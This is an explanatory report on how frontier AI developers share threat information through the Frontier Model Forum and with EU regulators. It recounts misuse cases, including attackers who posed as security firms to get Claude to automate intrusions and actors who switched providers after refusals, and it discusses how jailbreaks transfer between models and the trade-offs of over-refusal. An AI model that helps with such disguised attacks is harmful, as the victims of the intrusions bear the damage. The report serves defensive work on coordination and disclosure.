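# Threat information sharing among frontier AI developers and with regulators

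## Why AI developers exchange threat information

Threat information is knowledge about attacks on AI models, their misuse, dangerous capabilities or incidents that helps others prevent harm. Much of it comes from frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose AI models are among the most capable available. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange it through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit. Developers also share some of it with public authorities, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. In the European Union, the main recipient is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

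AI developers compete with one another, but they have a reason to cooperate on threats. People who abuse AI models sometimes use more than one company's service, and each company can see only the activity on its own.

### What one developer can see

A developer that runs its model as an online service can examine users' accounts, sign-up details and prompts, the model's answers, and any incident on its own systems. Investigators can learn a lot from these records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose Korean-speaking operators worked in narrow time windows and used each account for one kind of task. The activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had described. But OpenAI found no evidence that its models had generated the malicious files used in that campaign, and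 it could not independently establish who the operators were.

AI developers often see threats early. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic compared its position with that of a social media company, which usually notices an influence operation once the posts are circulating. Anthropic may catch the same operation while its operators are still choosing targets and writing material. Once the operation goes live, Anthropic can no longer observe it, so its staff turn to open-source research, data from other platforms and public reporting. Tips from outsiders can also start an investigation. One from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account behind a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

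For information sharing, the most important gap in an AI developer's view of a threat actor is what that actor does on rival services. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report on a largely automated spying campaign, Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how people used its own model, Claude.

### Actors who use several companies' models

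In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year came from an actor whose work, known as "A2Z", OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI credited Anthropic's published report with making the connection possible. Axios, in *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), interpreted the link as a sign that the actor was using both companies' tools. The dates fit equally well with an actor who lost access to one service and moved to the other. In either case, OpenAI recognised the overlap only after Anthropic had finished and published its investigation.

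In a criminal campaign in early 2026, one actor divided work between AI models. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking actor used exposed management ports and weak passwords to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The actor used at least two commercial AI providers, which AWS did not name. It relied mainly on one model to develop tools and plan attacks, and turned to a second for help moving further into a particular network. On one occasion, it gave the second model the victim's complete internal layout, including working credentials, and asked for a step-by-step plan.

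Amazon's investigators found all this on the actor's server, which the actor had left open to the internet. Neither provider could have seen all of it from its own logs. This matters because many requests are ambiguous on their own. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of prompts, such as requests to translate a text or modify code, that could come from an ordinary user or an attacker. Evidence from another provider may show which it is.

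Investigators outside the AI companies also uncovered a breach of Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025. The Israeli start-up Gambit Security found that the attacker had used Claude to find vulnerabilities and write scripts to exploit them, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts, according to a news report quoted in Bruce Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. The attacker reportedly also used ChatGPT, but accounts of this differ. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* reports that OpenAI said its tools had refused to comply. Gambit later described extensive use of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in both planning and execution, according to TechRadar's *Hackers use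 Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'*. Some of the attempts OpenAI refused may have been separate from the use Gambit described, but the public accounts do not make this clear.

Stolen access can also affect several developers at once. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tricked an AI vendor's automated test environment into revealing its API keys, the credentials that let software call a model, for several providers. An attacker with such keys appears in each provider's logs as a legitimate customer. The first provider to notice the theft can save the others time by warning them.

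Sharing among frontier developers would not catch all misuse, because a developer has no logs to share when someone runs its model on their own machines. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked for help with the wording. The user also claimed that colleagues had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run privately, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

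Published cases establish that both criminals and state-linked groups abuse models from more than one provider, but they do not support an estimate of how often this happens. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) gives an early example of actors who had apparently used, or tried to use, both OpenAI's models and those of another US laboratory. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. It considered the use of several models to be increasing but gave no count of such cases. Anthropic cautions that its published cases are the most notable ones and are not typical.

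### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them as follows.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing, usually ahead of any particular event | After an event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
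| Direction | Several ways at once | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Giving authorities awareness and oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies, as recipients | The company's own teams and affected parties |

Suppose a developer finds someone using its model to attack a hospital's network. Its security team closes the accounts, preserves the logs and works out what happened, which is incident response. If the attack seriously disrupts the hospital, the developer may also have to notify an authority, which is incident reporting. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI model or system directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed harms, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical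 infrastructure. The developer might also give other developers the attacker's network addresses and a description of the prompts, so that they can search their own services for the same traces. These traces are called misuse indicators, and passing them on is information sharing.

A developer that voluntarily briefs a government agency on a worrying capability is sharing information rather than making a mandatory report, even if the agency also receives mandatory reports from that developer. Near misses, when a serious incident could have happened but did not, may be subject to mandatory reporting or left to voluntary sharing, depending on how a law defines a reportable event. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing. It argues that very broad reporting duties make important cases harder to notice, and that companies will say less in a sharing forum if doing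 so can trigger a duty to report.

The second argument is plausible for any exchange that depends on goodwill, but it comes from an organisation whose members would have to do the reporting. If companies report near misses only voluntarily, a regulator cannot easily tell whether a year with few reports had few near misses or whether companies withheld them.

### Why a firm may hold back

Before the present exchange existed, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) described incident disclosure as a classic collective action problem. All developers would gain from cooperating, yet each does better by leaving the effort to others. A developer that discloses an incident in its own system damages its reputation, and it has little reason to accept the damage if it cannot trust competitors to disclose theirs.

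In a small example with invented numbers, six firms each hold one piece of threat information. A firm that shares its piece loses 3 units, and each of the other five gains 1. If *k* of the other firms share, a firm ends up with *k* units if it withholds and *k* − 3 if it shares.

| What the six firms do | Each giver nets | Each withholder nets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives | – | 0 |
| One gives | −3 | 1 |
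| Five give | 1 | 5 |
| All give | 2 | – |

A firm is better off by 3 if it withholds threat information, whatever the other five do, so no firm shares unprompted and all six end with nothing. If all six share, each has a net gain of 2.

One remedy is to share threat information only with developers that contribute their own. A developer that alone withholds information then gets 0 instead of 5, so it does better by contributing and getting 2. With *m* contributors, each nets (*m* − 1) − 3, so four members break even and at least five are needed for a gain. The first developers to join therefore want assurance that others will follow, which a signed agreement can provide.

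Repeated exchange also encourages firms to share. Suppose that after one firm withholds information, the others stop sharing for good. The firm gains 5 once instead of 2, then forgoes 2 in every later round. If *d* is the weight it puts on the next round relative to the present one, steady cooperation is worth 2/(1 − *d*), which is at least 5 when *d* is 0.6 or more. A firm that gives the future enough weight will therefore keep sharing, provided that the others would notice if it stopped. This condition is hard to meet because outsiders can rarely tell whether a firm withheld a finding or never had one.

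The example leaves out any benefit to the developer sharing the information, and real developers do publish threat reports unprompted. Publishing may earn them credit with customers and governments, or hinder an attacker who also targets them. But they choose which cases to publish, and the cases that are least harmful for them to disclose may not be the most useful to a rival. By the example's arithmetic, some information should not be shared at all, such as information whose disclosure would do 6 units of harm to its holder and bring the others only 5 units of benefit combined.

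The drawbacks of sharing vary. The Frontier Model Forum says developers share less when they fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability, or when they are unsure what the law allows. Competition law adds to that uncertainty because it restricts what rivals may tell each other. A useful account of an attack may also expose secrets, such as how a company's safeguards work or who its customers are. Shared material can also leak, and a working jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse, is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

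### How the channels developed

The companies' channel and the EU's rules developed separately. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) dates from July 2023, and its mandate, according to *FMF Information Sharing*, was to establish a trusted and secure way for industry, civil society and government to share information. The member firms signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and the FMF announced it on March 28. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. As of May 2026, the FMF was still piloting the exchange among its six members and exploring sharing with governments.

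The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signatories use the voluntary code to show compliance with the AI Act, and it includes commitments on reporting serious incidents. In August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models.

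## From a detected case to a record another company can use

A developer that finds misuse of its model holds account files, conversation logs and theories about who is responsible. Most of this is no use to a competitor, and some of it should never be shared with one. In the hospital attack described earlier, the developer's staff would have to decide which details to pass on, remove information about users and victims, state how sure they are, and limit who may see the record. The receiving company then has to check the record against its own accounts and should ideally report back.

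### Finding the case and choosing what to extract

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and open-source material. They review the activity, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They then use the findings to improve safeguards, and share what is relevant with governments, partners and the public. These steps can overlap. During its September 2025 investigation of an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

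Suppose the investigators of the hospital attack find 12 accounts that connected from the same two rented servers, paid in the same unusual way and reused a prompt template. They also recover a jailbreak, find that the model completed a step of the intrusion that their tests had suggested it could not, and reconstruct a timeline. They could write four kinds of record from this.

| Record | Content in the hospital case | Useful life | Use to another developer's defenders | What a rival might learn commercially |
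|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse indicator | Server addresses, payment pattern, prompt template | Days to months, until the attackers change them | Searching for the same attackers | Little, unless it identifies a customer |
| Jailbreak record | The inputs, the model version, how often they worked | Until the developer fixes the weakness or replaces the model | Testing their own safeguards | How the sender's safeguards work and where they fail |
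| Capability finding | The task, the tools the model had, the human help it needed | As long as models of that level are in use | Testing their own models for the same ability | How well the sender's models perform, perhaps including unreleased ones |
| Incident record | Timeline, cause, damage, response | Years for the lessons, less for technical details | Preparing their own response | Security failures, customers, legal exposure |

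The lifetimes are rough estimates. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gil Gekker, Rachel Steratore and colleagues, draws on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society, and warns that AI vulnerabilities found today may become irrelevant within months as models change. Some indicators expire much sooner. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic described in September 2026 had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rebuild it until it went undetected. A fingerprint of one version might match nothing the next day. Habits such as reusing a prompt template may last longer, because attackers have to change how they work to get rid of them.

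The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that Forum members have exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks. In tests on 380 pairs of openly available models, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that jailbreaks carry over from one model to the other more reliably when the jailbreaks are strong and the models are similar. A recipient therefore has to try a jailbreak on its own model to know how useful the record is.

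### Removing user data and rating confidence

The record of the hospital case should help another developer find the attackers without identifying patients, staff or innocent customers. Some details are easy to remove, such as patient names that the attackers pasted into a prompt. The hospital's internal network addresses are a harder decision, because they identify the victim but may also show how the attackers moved from one machine to another.

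*A SoK for SoCs* (2026) tested how well language models decide which details to remove from incident reports. The study inserted personal and organisational details into the reports, then asked each model to list what to remove and suggest replacements. It ran every report twice, once with instructions to protect the victim's privacy and once with instructions to keep the report useful. The models removed too much when told to protect privacy and too little when told to keep the report useful. The paper treats the decision to keep or remove such details as a policy question. A company therefore has to settle its rules before it automates the work, and privacy law limits the rules it can choose.

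Account details can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys and used software that blended the requests into the rightful owners' traffic. If Anthropic had passed on the names attached to those keys, other companies would have searched for the theft victims instead of the hacktivist.

The record should also state how confident the investigators are in each finding. They may be almost certain that the two servers took part in the hospital attack, fairly confident that one group controlled all 12 accounts, and unsure who the group is. A single confidence rating for the whole record would hide these differences. Outsiders who see less evidence may also be more cautious. Anthropic attributed GTG-1002 to a Chinese state-sponsored group, whereas MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods,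 describes the actor as having a "likely China nexus".

Automated drafting can make a record look more certain than the evidence allows. In another experiment in *A SoK for SoCs*, models turned the findings from one intrusion into a structured threat record. Every model could produce a technically valid file, but all of them included more links between the items than the findings supported. A recipient's software would accept such a file without flagging the unsupported links.

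Investigators' confidence in the facts of a case is separate from the case's severity. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a risk score from 0 to 100 that Anthropic uses for people who misuse its models. The score adds ratings for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. If Anthropic multiplied the ratings instead, someone who had built working malware but had no known victim could score zero. Investigators can use the total to decide which cases need attention first, but it does not measure how sure they are of the facts.

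### Formats and handling labels

Security teams already have a common format for threat records called STIX, maintained by the standards body OASIS. It represents an attack as a set of linked, machine-readable objects. One object might record a server address, another a piece of malware, and a third the relationship between them. A companion standard, TAXII, defines how one organisation's systems send these records to another's. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) recommends adding AI-specific fields so that companies can exchange information about attacks on models through systems they already use.

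The attackers' server addresses would fit easily into STIX, but their prompt template would not. The threat-intelligence tool developer dogesec points out that STIX has no standard object for natural-language input. Analysts therefore put prompts in general text fields, where another company's software may not look for them.

dogesec proposes a custom object for the prompt and a separate one for the analyst's judgement of what its author intended. Its sample judgement has a confidence rating of 85, which the sender can revise without altering the prompt. But 85 from one company may not mean the same as 85 from another unless they agree on how to assign the number. OASIS also requires a formal definition for every extension to STIX, and a custom object is only useful if the recipient's software supports it.

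A STIX pattern matches literal text, so attackers can avoid it by changing a few words. dogesec favours rules that match a prompt's meaning, partly by using a language model. These rules can catch more variants, but two companies that apply the same rule with different models may get different results.

The danger of a prompt also depends on the system that receives it. The same text may be harmless in an ordinary chat but dangerous when the model can run commands on a hospital's network. A good record of a jailbreak or capability would include the model version, the tools available to the model, and how often repeated attempts produced the same result. dogesec finds this kind of context difficult to express in STIX.

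MITRE's ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, has a related gap. Guru and colleagues mapped 13,873 actions by 832 banned accounts to the catalogue. GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of actors they rated medium risk, yet it received the maximum score of 100. It stood out because an AI agent chained the techniques together with little human help, and ATT&CK had no identifier for that. In June 2026 Anthropic was discussing changes with MITRE. Gekker and colleagues also want to extend ATT&CK and STIX, and advise against building a parallel system for AI.

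Before delivery, the sender labels the record to show how far the recipient may pass it on. Security teams can use the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. FIRST has used the current version since August 2022. The protocol has four labels, which the developer in the hospital case might apply as follows.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Example from the hospital case |
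|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | The hospital's internal network layout |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | The attackers' server addresses and payment pattern |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community | A description of the attackers' methods |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A general warning to hospitals |

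The sender can add restrictions, and a recipient needs the sender's explicit permission to share more widely than the label allows. But the labels only control who may see the information. AI developers have to agree separately on other terms, such as whether a recipient of TLP:AMBER prompts may use them to train a misuse detector and how long it may keep them.

The sender can deliver the record automatically through TAXII or simply send an encrypted message to a known contact. It does not have to wait until the record is complete, and could send the server addresses on the first day and the analysis a week later. Gekker and colleagues recommend putting speed and usefulness ahead of completeness.

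### Matching and feedback

Suppose the recipient has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to the hospital's attackers. Its search for the payment pattern catches 80% of the attackers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others. Because nearly 10 million accounts are innocent, the search flags about 1,000 of them along with 80 of the attackers' accounts, so only about 7% of the matches are correct.

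The recipient then checks which of these accounts also used the prompt template. This second indicator also catches 80% of the attackers' accounts, but it wrongly flags 1% of other accounts, a hundred times the first indicator's rate.

| Search | Attackers' accounts | Other accounts | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment pattern alone | 80 | About 1,000 | 80 / 1,080 = 7% |
| Payment pattern and prompt template | 0.8 × 80 = 64 | 0.01 × 1,000 = about 10 | 64 / 74 = 86% |

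A fairly imprecise second indicator therefore turns an almost useless list into a good one. But the combined search misses 36 of the attackers' 100 accounts, while the payment pattern alone misses 20. Even the better list is unsuitable for automatic bans, because about one account in seven does not belong to the attackers. However, a team can review 74 accounts by hand much faster than 1,080.

The calculation assumes that, within the attackers' accounts and within the innocent accounts, a match on the payment pattern does not make a match on the prompt template any more or less likely. This assumption can easily fail. For example, customers of one legitimate security-testing firm might pay in the same way and use the same template. If half of the 1,000 wrongly flagged accounts also matched the template, 500 would remain and only 11% of the matches would be correct.

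Old indicators produce fewer true matches but just as many false ones. Suppose the attackers change how they pay for most of their accounts, so that the first indicator catches only 20% of the attackers' accounts. It still flags about 1,000 innocent accounts, and its share of correct matches falls to 2%. Senders can limit the damage by giving each indicator an expiry date.

Dates can also narrow the search. Suppose the record shows that the attackers opened all their accounts in a particular week, and 100,000 of the recipient's accounts, including all 100 of the attackers', date from that week. If the error rates stay the same, the payment pattern alone finds 80 of the attackers' accounts and about 10 others, so 89% of the matches are correct. That is a higher percentage than the combined search achieves across all 10 million accounts, and fewer of the attackers' accounts are missed.

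After reviewing the matches, the recipient can tell the sender which indicators worked and which flagged innocent customers. The sender can then correct or withdraw a bad indicator before more companies act on it. The recipient may also have found new server addresses, which could help the sender discover accounts it had missed. However, an exact count of matches would show a rival how much abuse the recipient had on its service, so the recipient may prefer to report only that an indicator was useful, out of date or too broad.

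### Public threat reports

A developer can also publish its findings. OpenAI and Anthropic issue reports on the misuse of their models, and Google's threat intelligence group does so for Gemini. Anyone can use these reports, including small AI developers and security teams that don't belong to a private exchange. Malpedia, a threat library run by Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, indexes Anthropic's reports under the names of the actors they describe.

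OpenAI recognized the "A2Z" actor in a report by Anthropic, which is evidence that publication can help a rival connect two cases. But publication has no built-in route for feedback. Attackers can also read the reports, so a developer has reason to leave out details that would show attackers how they were detected.

Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002 describes each phase of the group's campaign, from choosing targets to documenting stolen data, and the mostly open-source tools the group used. According to Anthropic, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms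 and presented the attacks as defensive testing.

The report lists no network addresses, domains or file fingerprints, so outside defenders could not search their own logs for them, and other AI developers could not use them to check whether the group also had accounts on their services. Fingerprints of the open-source tools would have helped little, because legitimate security testers use the same software. Addresses of the group's servers would have been more useful, at least until the group moved to new ones.

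Another developer could still learn from the behaviour in the report. Claude received thousands of requests at peak times, with sustained rates of several operations per second, and each task could look legitimate on its own. A developer could search for accounts with similar activity, but it would also find many customers running legitimate automated software. Such a broad sign works best alongside a second one, as the matching arithmetic shows. MITRE added the campaign to its catalogue and described the group's methods, such as splitting an attack into small tasks for AI agents.

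Anthropic says it notified the relevant authorities and industry partners, and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. It does not name them or describe what it gave them. Some may have received network addresses and other indicators privately, but the public account does not show whether rival AI developers were among them. Anthropic published the report about two months after it detected the campaign.

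Anthropic's September 2026 report offers defenders more to search for. Several of its cyber cases have sections for indicators such as the attackers' network addresses, domains and Telegram groups. The report also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to the US radio station WDBO. But Anthropic disrupted the activity between December 2025 and August 2026, so some of the indicators may have been up to nine months old when they became public. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic shares indicators with government and industry partners on an ongoing basis. Those partners may have received the indicators while the attackers were still using them, but other developers had to wait for the report.

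## How the Frontier Model Forum's agreement works

Some of the attackers' network addresses that Anthropic published in September 2026 may have been months old by then. A private channel could deliver such details while the attackers are still using them. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) set one up for its six members, who signed an agreement on it in March 2025. The FMF has since published what kinds of information members may share and how recipients may use it, but not the agreement itself.

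### How the members reached an agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the FMF spent about a year working with the firms' experts and lawyers before all six signed the agreement. They worked out which information the firms could exchange voluntarily and what legal protections they needed. Competition law was one reason they had to be careful.

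During that time the FMF also tried out briefings on findings its members had published. These covered several of Anthropic's jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat reports, and the FMF helped notify researchers doing similar work at the other firms. Because the findings were already public, the firms could learn whom to contact, and whether a briefing was useful, without trusting a rival with a secret. But the trial could not show whether a firm would tell its rivals about a weakness unknown outside the company.

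In June 2026, the FMF's executive director told a US House subcommittee that all members were party to a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The FMF elsewhere describes the agreement as enabling its signatories to share. This wording suggests that the agreement gives members permission and legal protection but does not oblige them to hand over particular findings. The FMF has not said whether a member that contributes nothing still receives what the others send. In the earlier example of six firms, whether a firm gains by withholding information depends on whether it would still receive the others' information.

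The firms that exchange the information also oversee the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which runs the exchange. Its board has one official from each member, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The FMF's operating revenue was about $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. That money also has to fund its work on safety practices and standards.

### What members may share

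The agreement covers three categories of information. The FMF wants to keep the exchange focused on serious risks to public safety and national security, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The hospital attack from the earlier example could produce a record in each category.

Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or make the model behave in unintended ways. Examples would be the jailbreak that the hospital's attackers used and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data to change its behaviour.

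Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A record could include the addresses of the servers the hospital's attackers used to run their jailbreak, or a warning that a criminal group is stealing API keys.

Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or operating autonomously in dangerous ways. In the hospital case, the developer could report that its model completed a step of the intrusion that earlier tests had suggested it couldn't. Anthropic published a real finding of this kind about its Mythos model, which Meserole describes as the first to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking ability. Through the FMF, a developer could privately tell its rivals about a similar finding before release, including which tools the model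 had and how much human help it needed.

The agreement's definition of threats covers attacks on AI models, but many of the published misuse cases involve people using a model to harm someone else. Someone who pays for an account and asks for propaganda posts does not need to break into the model or get around its safeguards. OpenAI recognised the "A2Z" influence operation from Anthropic's public report, and it is unclear whether a similar case would qualify for the private exchange. Members might interpret the categories broadly or contact each other directly, but under the published definitions, the agreement addresses only part of the problem of actors who use several companies' models.

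The exchange may also go further than the examples in the announcement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* lists safety classifiers, which are programs that screen prompts or answers for dangerous content, among the material the exchange is designed to handle. A recipient could run a shared classifier on its own service immediately, whereas it would first have to turn a written account of an attack into a safeguard. The notice says that most of the material does not relate to individuals, although some may include online identifiers, prompts and model outputs.

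### What recipients may do with it

A list of permitted uses determines how members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) may use a record they receive. Handling labels don't specify this. The FMF published nine categories of use in May 2026, and the examples below apply them to the hospital case.

| Permitted use | What a recipient could do | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Search for the attackers' accounts and build a profile of the group | Solely for safety and security |
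| Safe development of models | Create training examples that teach its model to resist the jailbreak | Safety-specific practices |
| Incident response | Prepare a procedure for a similar attack | Safety and security incidents |
| Model evaluations | Test whether its own model can complete the same intrusion step | Finding and reducing safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Adjust its filters to catch the attackers' prompt template | Safety and security only |
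| Safety research | Study why the jailbreak works on several models | Research that promotes responsible development and independent evaluation |
| Safety guidance | Change its internal rules on which requests need human review | Directly related to safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection | Set an alert for accounts that behave like the attackers' | Safety and security only |
| Vulnerability assessments | Look for the same weakness in its own systems | Safety and security assessments |

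The agreement lets members read shared information but use it only for certain purposes. A member may use a jailbreak shared by a rival to strengthen a safeguard, but not to make its product more attractive to customers. Without this limit, a firm would have good reason to withhold its most useful findings, since they could help a rival take its business.

Some cases are easy to decide. Suppose a member learns through the exchange that a rival's unreleased model can complete a difficult intrusion without human help. The member may test its own model for the same ability, but nothing on the list would let it launch a product sooner because the rival is further ahead than it had thought.

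Even then, people who have read the finding will still know about it when they next discuss release plans. A company can limit this by giving the records only to safety and security staff. The FMF says the exchange brings together the teams working on technical solutions to the risks, but it has not said whether members must restrict the records to those teams.

Training a model is a harder case because the same training can make it safer and more useful. Suppose a member receives a large collection of jailbreaks that attackers have used to get hacking help. It generates new training examples from them, then tests its model on 1,000 attack prompts and 1,000 harmless questions from security professionals. The figures below are invented.

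| | Before training | After training on refusals alone | After training on refusals and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts the model answers | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless questions the model refuses | 200 | 300 | 80 |

If the training examples contain only refusals, the model blocks more attacks but also turns away more legitimate customers. If the company adds harmless questions that resemble the attacks, the model gets better at telling them apart. It blocks just as many attacks and refuses 120 fewer harmless questions than before the training. Customers would notice, and some might choose the model because of it.

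The FMF explicitly allows members to address known safety gaps by generating synthetic data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The second kind of training therefore appears to be permitted, even though it also improves the product. A ban on any commercial benefit would limit the recipient to the first kind, which is no safer and less useful. A better test is whether safety was the main purpose. It is unclear from the published descriptions which rule applies.

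A rule about purpose is hard to enforce because most of the evidence is inside the recipient's company. The sender could add a few distinctive, invented prompts to its jailbreak collection and later check whether the recipient's model shows signs of having been trained on them. At best, this would show that the recipient had used the collection in training, which the agreement allows, but not for what purpose.

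Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber give selected defenders access to models with strong cyber capabilities. A member that uses shared attack records to improve such a service helps defenders and may also gain customers. The FMF limits vulnerability assessments to an organisation's own systems, which would rule out using the records to assess a customer's network under that heading. But it also allows members to improve "threat detection systems" for security purposes. It doesn't specify whether this includes systems they sell, so members could disagree in good faith about what is allowed.

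### What the FMF has reported about results

In February 2026, about eleven months after the agreement, the FMF announced that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers. They had exchanged jailbreak repositories, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The FMF said this had supported the firms' efforts to make their models safer.

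The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. The resources include guidance on what models should output and data for testing how they respond. Developers have reason to work on these privately, because a good test set contains requests that would help an attacker, and a guide to borderline cases shows which requests the safeguards don't block.

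The Frontier Model Forum planned to say more about the resources later in 2026. As of 10 September, its *Publications* list had no entry under that description.

By May the FMF was making the stronger claim that shared information had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not identify any of them. All these results are self-reported, and the FMF has published no counts, response times or outside audit to support them.

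The claims are consistent with very different levels of sharing. All six members might exchange new threat information every week and act on it within hours, or a few might have exchanged large collections of old jailbreaks once and used them to improve some filters. A one-time exchange would still be worthwhile, but it would do little against an attacker who moves from one company's service to another within a day.

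Three figures would narrow the range: how many records members sent in each category, the typical delay between finding a threat and sharing it, and how often recipients changed something as a result. Yearly totals for all members combined would not reveal how much abuse any one company had found. They would also indicate little about quality, since members could raise the count by sending more low-value records, so the delay and the share of useful records would be more informative.

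Outside reporting provides some evidence that FMF members use the channel, but not that it has improved safety. A Bloomberg report carried in the Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, describes the three companies sharing information through the FMF about attempts to copy their models. OpenAI confirmed that it took part.

### What remains private

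*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, November 2025) noted that very few public details existed about how FMF members exchange information. The list of permitted uses has since become public, but the text of the agreement, the volume of information exchanged and any penalties for misuse are still private. The FMF has not said who decides when two members disagree about a permitted use.

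How the agreement handles penalties and disputes matters because the members are competitors and a breach would be hard to detect. A firm deciding whether to share information about an unreleased model's capabilities needs to know what would happen if a rival misused that information. The members presumably know, since they signed the agreement, but outsiders cannot tell whether the purpose limit is an enforceable duty or depends mainly on goodwill.

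Keeping the agreement's rules secret is harder to justify than keeping the threat information secret. An attacker could use a repository of working jailbreaks but would gain little from knowing how members settle disputes. The full contract might include details of security procedures or legal advice that members have good reason to protect, but the FMF could leave those out and publish the terms on use, penalties and disputes.

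### Narrow scope and its critics

The Frontier Model Forum deliberately keeps the agreement narrow. It argues that a well-defined set of risks helps it get information to the people who can fix a problem. With a vague mandate, participants could receive a flood of reports they cannot use, and important findings might reach nobody because no one was responsible for them. Meserole likewise told Congress that channels for frontier risks should favour "signal rather than volume".

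Leaks are another reason to limit the number of participants. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a particular jailbreak, independently of the others. With six firms in the exchange, the sender has five recipients, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 30 firms, it is 1 − 0.98²⁹, or about 44%. New participants may also have weaker security than existing ones, which would raise the risk further.

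A small group of large developers can also protect many people, because their models have many users. But some frontier developers are outside the FMF, including xAI, which makes the Grok models, and all the Chinese developers. If the six members block a jailbreak and tell nobody else, attackers can try it on a model whose developer has had no warning.

Independent researchers, who often find the weaknesses that members need to know about, have a different complaint. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes research on universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. The researchers combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models.

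An outsider who discovers a jailbreak that works on several companies' models cannot submit it directly to the FMF's exchange, which the 2025 announcement limits to member firms. They can report it to one member and hope that firm tells the others, or contact each company separately. The case for secrecy is a little weaker because attackers can also combine public techniques, but a tested collection would still save them the work of finding out which combinations succeed.

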